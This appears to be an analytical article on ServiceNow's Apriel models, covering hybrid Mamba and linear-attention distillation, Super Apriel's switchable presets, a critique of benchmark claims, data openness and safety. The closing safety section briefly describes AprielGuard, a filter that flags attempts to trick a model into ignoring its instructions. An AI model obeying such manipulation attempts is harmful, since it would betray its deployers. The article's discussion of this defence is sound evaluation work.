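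Answers to MMLU-Pro questions shrank from 3,500 tokens to 1,900, which is odd because the penalty starts at 14,000. The training probably discouraged habits that lengthen every answer. The team had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, split the AIME traces into steps. The number of steps barely changed, but in correct answers each step was about 35% shorter. Steps that only repeated earlier results fell from 21.4% of the total to 14.2%, while steps that checked a result rose from 5.3% to 8.1%.

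### Apriel-H1

Attention is one kind of token mixer, the part of a layer that passes information between positions in the text. In Apriel-H1, ServiceNow replaced many of the attention layers with a cheaper mixer called Mamba. A Mamba layer keeps a block of numbers *h*, called the state, and updates it at every token:

*h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *C*ₜ*h*ₜ

Here *x* is the input for the current token and *y* is the output. *A* sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, *B* sets what it adds, and *C* sets what it reads out. The layer computes all three anew for each token. The state never grows, so processing token 30,000 takes no more computation than processing token 1,000. But the layer has to compress the whole text into a fixed space, so it loses details that attention could have looked up.

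The team used distillation to convert the 50-layer Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker into a hybrid with Mamba layers in place of some attention layers, training the hybrid to match the original's probabilities for each next token. According to the *Apriel-H1* paper, they first skipped each layer in turn and replaced the 25 whose absence lowered the MMLU score least. Each Mamba layer started with weights copied from the attention it replaced. Beyond 25 layers, this ranking became unreliable because layers that could be skipped individually were important in combination. The team then tried a Mamba layer in each remaining position, trained it for 100 steps, and converted the positions where the hybrid came closest to the original. They increased the number of Mamba layers from 25 to 27, 30, 34, 37 and 40, with more distillation after each step.

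After extra SFT, the version with 30 Mamba layers generates 1.9 to 2.1 times as many tokens per second as the original. Scholak's slides on *Apriel-H1* show it scoring lower than the original on AIME'24 (65 vs. 70) and GPQA (55 vs. 59), but higher on MATH-500 (92 vs. 90). With 40 Mamba layers, the speed-up reaches 3.4 times, but the scores drop further.

ServiceNow's launch results don't include a test of tool use over several turns, which is what it wants its agents to do. Ostapenko and colleagues later tested Apriel-H1 on τ²-Bench, which measures this by having the model serve a simulated customer. Apriel-H1 scored 4.7, compared with 62.6 for Apriel-1.6. They did not test the Nemotron model that Apriel-H1 was converted from, so the conversion may not have caused the low score.

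The success of the conversion depended on the training data. The team first distilled on ordinary pre-training text because it thought the new layers needed to see the same range of material as the old ones had. The hybrids lost reasoning ability, sometimes dramatically, and mixing in SFT data did not fix it. The team solved the problem by training on reasoning traces from the original model's SFT data.

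ServiceNow's article on *Apriel-H1* attributes this to the role of attention in a reasoning model. Some parts of attention retrieve facts from thousands of tokens back, and others recognise and continue a chain of logic. Replacing attention with Mamba layers breaks these mechanisms, and the new layers must learn to produce the same results another way. Long proofs use the mechanisms constantly, but most web text hardly needs them, so training on web text does little to help the new layers replace them.

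This is plausible, but ServiceNow published no scores from the failed runs. Super Apriel's conversion also succeeded even though reasoning traces and other SFT examples made up only 29% of its distillation data, almost half of which involved images. However, it ran for nearly five times as many tokens, and the team also trained each layer to match the teacher's internal numbers, which may have made the data matter less.

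Apriel-H1 took 76.8 billion tokens of further training. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, a hybrid trained from scratch on 20 trillion tokens, was faster and scored slightly higher on average, 0.77 to 0.76. It ran at 4.6 times the speed of the Nemotron-based Apriel. Anyone can download either model, so on these figures Nvidia's is the better choice for a user. Conversion makes more sense for a developer that already has a model it wants to keep.

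### Super Apriel

Users of Apriel-H1 must pick one balance of speed and quality in advance. Super Apriel, released in April 2026, has four trained mixers in each of its 48 layers, and the operator chooses which to run. Any one combination uses about 15 billion of the model's 25 billion parameters.

| Mixer | What it can draw on | Cost per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | Every earlier token | 1.00 |
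| Sliding window attention | The last 4,096 tokens | 0.48 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | A fixed-size memory whose parts fade at different rates | 0.21 |
| Gated DeltaNet | A fixed-size memory that fades at a single rate | 0.14 |

The last two resemble Mamba but update their memory more precisely. Each stores values under keys and erases the old value under a key before writing a new one.

Ostapenko and colleagues trained all the mixers together. At each step they randomly picked one of the four for each layer and trained the resulting model to imitate an existing Apriel model, updating only the mixers. They used Apriel-1.5 as the teacher for 197 billion tokens and Apriel-1.6 for another 69 billion. The distillation took about 70,000 H100 GPU-hours, roughly three-quarters of what ServiceNow had used to train Apriel-5B from scratch. The team then did supervised fine-tuning on 60 billion tokens,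 limited to eight mixer combinations that they expected people to use.

Choosing those combinations was hard because four options in each of 48 layers give 4⁴⁸, or about 8 × 10²⁸, possibilities. The team scored about 1,000 of them by how much probability each gave to the teacher's solutions to mathematics problems. They then fitted a simple formula that predicts the score by adding one number for the mixer in each layer and one for each pair of neighbouring layers. Because only neighbouring layers interact in the formula, a program can work through the layers in order, keeping only the best partial solution for each count of each type of mixer and each latest choice. Within seconds, it finds the combination with the best predicted score for every level of compute. The team tested these combinations on the real model, refitted the formula and repeated the search.

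The formula estimates the time per token by adding up the time each layer takes, with no fixed overhead. If an attention layer takes 1 unit of time at 16,000 tokens, a Gated DeltaNet layer takes 0.14. A model with 12 attention layers and 36 Gated DeltaNet layers would therefore take 12 × 1 + 36 × 0.14 = 17.04 units, compared with 48 for full attention, making it about 2.8 times as fast. The 12 attention layers would account for 70% of the remaining time, so even if the other 36 took no time, the model would be at most four times as fast as with full attention. The estimate is off by 7.6% on average for mixtures with at least three layers of each type. It fails when a stack of fast layers includes only one or two attention layers, which slow the current serving software far more than the formula predicts.

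The table shows five of the presets. The column headings give the decoding speed for 32,000-token answers, relative to full attention.

| | 1.0× | 2.9× | 4.8× | 6.9× | 10.7× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention layers | 48 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sliding window layers | 0 | 26 | 25 | 16 | 10 |
| Kimi Delta layers | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 | 5 |
| Gated DeltaNet layers | 0 | 4 | 16 | 19 | 33 |
| Speed at 16,000 tokens | 1.0× | 1.5× | 2.2× | 2.7× | 4.2× |
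| Average quality kept | 100% | 96% | 94% | 81% | 77% |
| MATH-500 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.4 | 90.4 | 90.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.6 | 69.2 | 64.8 | 52.6 | 50.2 |
| τ²-Bench | 56.7 | 30.7 | 46.2 | 28.6 | 23.4 |
| AIME'25, strict format | 82.7 | 80.0 | 74.4 | 26.7 | 24.4 |
| Finding a planted fact | 100.0 | 98.8 | 57.0 | 28.0 | 27.4 |

The planted fact is somewhere in 16,000 tokens of other text, and mixers with a short window or a fixed memory mostly lose it. The quality average excludes this test. Including it would lower the fastest preset's average from 77% to about 73% of the full-attention score.

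Mathematics scores drop least as the presets get faster, as one would expect after a search that scored combinations only on mathematics. Even these scores depend heavily on how answers are marked. On the same AIME'25 problems, the fastest preset scores 66.7 when the marker looks for the answer anywhere in the text and 24.4 when the answer has to be in a set format. Tool use gets worse even at lower speedups. The 2.9× preset keeps 96% of quality on average but loses almost half its τ²-Bench score, though the 4.8× preset does better, so some of that loss may be chance. The full-attention preset matches Apriel-1.6 on average (74.2 to 73.9) but scores ten points lower on LiveCodeBench.

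The largest speed-ups also depend on a slow baseline, full attention, which lost about half its speed between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, then nearly two-thirds between 16,000 and 32,000. If its speed had only halved again, the 10.7× speed-up would be about 7.7×. The team measured speed with answers of fixed length, so the tests don't show whether the weaker presets write longer answers, which would offset some of the speed-up. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano 30B ran at 4.1 times the baseline speed in the same tests and averaged 72.6, against 69.7 for Super Apriel's 4.8× preset.

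Switching presets takes 5 to 15 seconds, so an operator could run full attention when demand is low and switch to a faster preset when it rises. ServiceNow is still working on switching presets for each request. In an early version, keeping full attention loaded beside one of the fast presets cut that preset's speed-up from 2.1 times to 1.4 times, because the extra weights left less memory for generating answers.

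Speculative decoding also lets Super Apriel use its fast mixers without losing quality. A fast combination of mixers drafts eight tokens, and the full-attention combination checks them in a single pass and keeps those it accepts. The draft combination that needs the least compute, with Gated DeltaNet in every layer, had the highest estimated speed. The team tested this only on mathematics, where the fast mixers lose the least quality, so the gain on long documents could be smaller.

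## How well do the claims about scores, openness and safety hold up?

In late 2025 ServiceNow could fairly claim to have the strongest open-weight reasoning model of its size. Whether Apriel also equals much larger models, as the company claims, depends on which tests one counts. ServiceNow has published weights and code but says little about its data. It offers hardly any evidence on the safety of the 15-billion-parameter models.

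### The Nemotron model

In *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker*, ServiceNow's team claims that the model "matches or exceeds" models with 32 billion parameters. They compared it on 14 tests with two of these, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and LG's EXAONE-Deep-32B. This is a selection of the results:

| Test | Apriel | QwQ | EXAONE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise RAG (answering from company documents) | 69.2 | 65.2 | 52.1 |
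| MixEval (questions of many kinds) | 82.8 | 77.3 | 80.6 |
| IFEval | 84.6 | 82.8 | 83.1 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 90.8 | 91.6 |
| BFCL-live (calling software tools) | 75.4 | 79.0 | 75.4 |
| AIME'25 | 60.0 | 68.7 | 64.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 57.4 | 66.7 | 65.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 54.6 | 65.9 | 62.4 |

The claim is about right for EXAONE. Apriel leads it on six of the 14 tests, trails on six and ties on two, though one of the leads is only a hundredth of a point. Apriel leads QwQ on only five tests: the first four in the table and MT-Bench, which grades conversation. QwQ leads on six of the seven academic tests, mostly by 5 to 11 points.

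Enterprise RAG is the test closest to what ServiceNow's customers need, but it is internal and outsiders can't run it. The team also tracked scores on it while deciding which versions of the model to merge, so the final score is probably slightly inflated.

The team goes further in its list of contributions, claiming "state-of-the-art performance" on seven enterprise tests and five academic ones. In the team's own tables, Apriel came first on three of the seven enterprise tests and none of the academic ones. Still, it is less than half the size of QwQ and wrote shorter reasoning traces on the four tests where the team compared them. For a buyer with one GPU, these advantages may be worth losing 5 to 11 points on science and programming questions.

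### Apriel-1.5 and DeepSeek-R1

For Apriel-1.5, ServiceNow relied mainly on Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests language models and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. Version 3 of the index was a plain average of ten tests. Apriel-1.5 scored 52, the same as DeepSeek-R1-0528, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's very large reasoning model. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 68.

The ten scores in the table come from *Apriel-1.5-15B-Thinker* and ServiceNow's announcement of Apriel-1.6. Artificial Analysis produced all of them except those in the column for ServiceNow's own run.

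| Test | R1-0528 | Apriel-1.5 | Apriel-1.5, ServiceNow's run | Apriel-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 84.9 | 77.3 | 76.5 | 79 |
| GPQA Diamond | 81.3 | 71.3 | 70.6 | 73 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions in many fields) | 14.9 | 12.0 | 11.0 | 10 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.0 | 72.8 | 71.6 | 81 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 40.3 | 34.8 | 36.5 | 37 |
| AIME'25 | 76.0 | 87.5 | 83.7 | 88 |
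| IFBench (obeying precise instructions) | 39.6 | 61.7 | 60.5 | 69 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 54.7 | 20.0 | 26.3 | 50 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line work) | 14.9 | 9.9 | 5.7 | 14 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom (customer support) | 36.5 | 68.4 | 57.8 | 69 |
| Average | 52.0 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 57 |

Apriel-1.5 and R1 have equal overall scores, although R1 leads on seven of the ten tests. Apriel wins the other three (AIME, IFBench and τ²-Bench) by wide margins, averaging 72.5 to R1's 50.7. On the seven tests R1 wins, Apriel averages 42.6 and R1 52.6. The seven-test average is no fairer than the full one, since leaving out a model's three best tests will lower its average. But the two models perform very differently despite their equal totals, so a buyer should look at the individual tests.

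Two of Apriel's wins, on following instructions and serving customers, suit ServiceNow's business well, but its score of 20 on long documents does not. That test uses documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, the length of a technical manual or a long case history. ServiceNow fine-tuned the model on examples of at most about 49,000 tokens, most of them shorter than 32,000.

To its credit, ServiceNow also published its own total of 50, which is lower than the independent one. The team explains that it used a different judging model for two of the tests, marked AIME answers more strictly and set a shorter time limit on Terminal-Bench. About two-thirds of the gap comes from τ²-Bench, where the two runs differ by 10.6 points, which is more than many of the differences between models that companies advertise.

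ServiceNow's description of Apriel-1.5 as "frontier-level" is hard to defend. The model was 17 points behind GPT-5 and six behind gpt-oss-120b, the OpenAI model that wrote its training answers. It did beat gpt-oss-120b on LiveCodeBench and τ²-Bench. The claim about size is much better supported. Apriel-1.5 scored highest among the open-weight models of up to 40 billion parameters in the team's table, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, which came second with 46, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which had 43.

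Apriel-1.5 averaged 64.7 over 13 scores on image tasks, about five points behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. It was much better at describing charts (88.2) than at reasoning about them (50.1). Apriel-1.6 averaged 69.0, roughly level with both models.

### Apriel-1.6

Apriel-1.6 scored 57 on the same version of the index, up a little over five points. Three of those points come from the long-document test, where the score rose from 20 to 50. ServiceNow notes that the 50 depends on DCA (dual chunk attention), a way of running a model on longer texts than it was trained on. Without DCA the model scores 36 on that test, which would lower its index score to about 55.6. That would still be a clear improvement, but users whose software doesn't support DCA won't get the advertised result.

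ServiceNow's announcement also compares the two models on 25 text tests, but one of the gains comes mostly from mixing independent and internal scores. For τ²-Bench Telecom, the table uses the independent score of 69 for Apriel-1.6 but ServiceNow's internal score of 57.8 for Apriel-1.5, even though a note under the table attributes scores on the index's tests to Artificial Analysis. The apparent gain of 11 points shrinks to less than one point if Apriel-1.5's independent score of 68.4 is used instead.

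ServiceNow has published two different scores for Apriel-1.6 on WorkArena, a test of routine tasks on the company's own platform. The score is 50.2 in the announcement, below Apriel-1.5's 51.5, but 59.1 on the model card. The card's overall average is also 0.4 points higher, about what this one change would produce, so ServiceNow probably corrected the figure in one place and not the other. Even the higher score is below DeepSeek-R1's 63.9 and the 65.5 of GPT-5 mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, though one might have expected ServiceNow to do better on its own platform.

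The model is weakest at long tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in published software, it scored 23, compared with 61 for GPT-5 mini and 64 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also trailed both by more than 20 points on GAIA, which tests multi-step research tasks. These results matter because ServiceNow promotes the model for agents. However, its average over 23 tests was slightly higher than gpt-oss-120b's, at 53.2 or 53.6 (depending on which WorkArena score is right) compared with 52.6.

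### Where the models stand now

Neither Apriel model appears to have a score on Artificial Analysis' current index. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Its Japanese-language page on the older model, *Apriel-v1.5-15B-Thinkerの知能、性能、料金の分析*, marks the model as deprecated and its score as not applicable. The page on the newer model, *Apriel-v1.6-15B-Thinker*, gives no score.

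The last scores come from the spring of 2026, when an earlier version was in use. Dataconomy, which republishes the firm's data, listed Apriel-1.6 at 27.6 in late March and Apriel-1.5 at 28.3 a few days later, a gap too small to separate them. The drop from 57 reflects a different set of tests, not a worse model. For comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the lead that April with 60 and the best open-weight models at 54. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported the same month that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B, less than twice Apriel's size, scored 37 without a reasoning trace and 42 with one.

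Small models have improved since then. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on the current index. Inkling 2 Mini, a 26-billion-parameter open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 20 in November 2026. It also shares first place in Artificial Analysis' German-language ranking of small open-weight models, *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, which uses a different measure, the Progress Index. No Apriel model is in the top twelve, though the list includes a 7-billion-parameter model and MiniCPM5-15B, which has as many parameters as Apriel but uses only 2.8 billion of them for each token.

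### What is open

ServiceNow's team wrote that it was releasing the Apriel-1.5 weights, "all training recipes" and its evaluation protocols under the MIT licence to let others reproduce the work. The weights are public, and the licence is one of the most permissive. ServiceNow has also published Fast-LLM and PipelineRL, its software for pre-training and reinforcement learning (RL), and papers describing the main stages of training.

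An outsider still couldn't repeat the training, because the data are missing. The European Open Source AI Index's *Apriel* (2026) credits ServiceNow with public weights and well-documented code but found no information on either the pre-training or the fine-tuning data. That assessment is slightly harsh, since ServiceNow does give the proportions of some mixes and the number of fine-tuning examples. For the Nemotron model, it also used NVIDIA's open datasets, and it has published a collection of reasoning answers generated with a 32-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek-R1. But repeating the training would require the documents themselves, and for Apriel-1.5's continual pre-training (CPT), ServiceNow doesn't even give the number of tokens.

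Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* awards up to 18 points and converts the total to a score out of 100. Open weights and a licence like MIT earn all six points for availability. Another six are for access to the training data and the right to reuse them, and Apriel would earn few of those. Models such as Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, score 89 because their makers publish the data. ServiceNow could not fully match them because it started from Mistral's weights, and Mistral has not released its training data.

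Apriel-Reasoner is the most reproducible model in the family, even though ServiceNow hasn't released it. Its starting weights, data and recipe are all public, so a well-equipped university group could try to reproduce it. Anyone can download Super Apriel, but to repeat its distillation they would have to obtain the data and use about 30 times as much computing time as Apriel-Reasoner needs.

Since August 2025, EU law has required providers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of their training data. A company that modifies someone else's model counts as a provider if the modification used more than a third as much computation as the original training. When the original figure is unknown, as it is for Mistral's models, the European Commission's guidelines set the threshold at about 3.3 × 10²² operations. Apriel-1.5 took an estimated 1.5 × 10²³, so the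 duty probably applies to ServiceNow, though only for the data it added. The Apriel-1.6 model card has no such summary. In it, ServiceNow describes the continual pre-training data as "billions of tokens" from several fields and advises companies that deploy the model to follow the EU AI Act. ServiceNow may have published a summary elsewhere. It has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act.

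### Running Apriel-1.6

Apriel-1.6's weights are open, but some early users could not run the model because of its chat template, which converts a conversation into the exact format used in training. In a comment under ServiceNow's announcement, a reader who works on an enterprise software team wrote that the template failed in llama.cpp and vLLM, two of the most common programs for running open-weight models. Others had reported that the official demo fell into endless loops after a user's second message. According to the same reader, ServiceNow had addressed none of these problems a week after the release. The complaints came even though ServiceNow had simplified the template for this version in response to feedback on Apriel-1.5.

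One possible cause of the loops is leaving the reasoning trace in earlier replies of a conversation. The model card requires those replies to contain only the final answer, and the model was not trained on input that includes the trace.

It is unclear whether ServiceNow fixed the template. In the summer of 2026 its model card still said that vLLM had not yet accepted the code needed for tool calls and reasoning traces, and it directed users to a modified copy of vLLM hosted under an individual's account. A bank's security team would probably object to this, though a hobbyist might not. The card showed 168 downloads in the previous month. That figure excludes copies that other people have converted and host themselves, but it is small for a model aimed at large organisations.

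### Safety

ServiceNow says the Apriel-1.5 release "prioritized performance, with safety mitigations included but not pursued to the same depth." All the mitigations were in the training data, where the team filtered out unsafe material and included fine-tuning examples on security, content moderation and robustness. Filtering keeps a model from learning harmful material at that stage, but it doesn't teach the model to refuse harmful requests, and the team doesn't say how many of the fine-tuning examples taught refusal. ServiceNow again included safety examples in the fine-tuning for Apriel-1.6, but it mentions no reward for safe behaviour in the reinforcement learning that followed.

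It is hard to tell how the models behave when someone tries to misuse them. None of the 14 tests for the Nemotron model, the ten for Apriel-1.5 or the 25 text tests for Apriel-1.6 measures safety, and independent testers don't seem to have measured it either. Artificial Analysis now includes a test of how often models invent facts, but has no result for Apriel-1.5.

In the model card for Apriel-1.6, ServiceNow leaves most of the safety work to the customer. It describes the model as unsuitable for medical, legal, financial or other high-risk uses "without safeguards", and asks deployers to test it against attacks and filter its outputs. Such disclaimers are common for open-weight models, but ServiceNow says it builds small models for customers that include hospitals and banks. ServiceNow promised "built-in data and safety guardrails" in Apriel 2.0, according to The Letter Two, and explicitly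 aimed that model at regulated industries, but may never have released it.

ServiceNow offers a separate safeguard model, AprielGuard, with 8 billion parameters. It checks prompts and replies for harmful content and for attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. ServiceNow trained it on open and synthetic data, including long conversations and records of agents at work. The company reports that AprielGuard outperforms two other open filters, Meta's Llama Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian, but some of the tests it used are private.

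AprielGuard also needs 16 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter. An 80 GB GPU that holds both it and a 15-billion-parameter Apriel model has about 34 GB left for working memory instead of 50, so it could work on about five 32,000-token answers at once instead of eight. AprielGuard filters harmful text, which is little help against errors that are more likely in office work, such as a wrong answer stated confidently or a change made to the wrong record.
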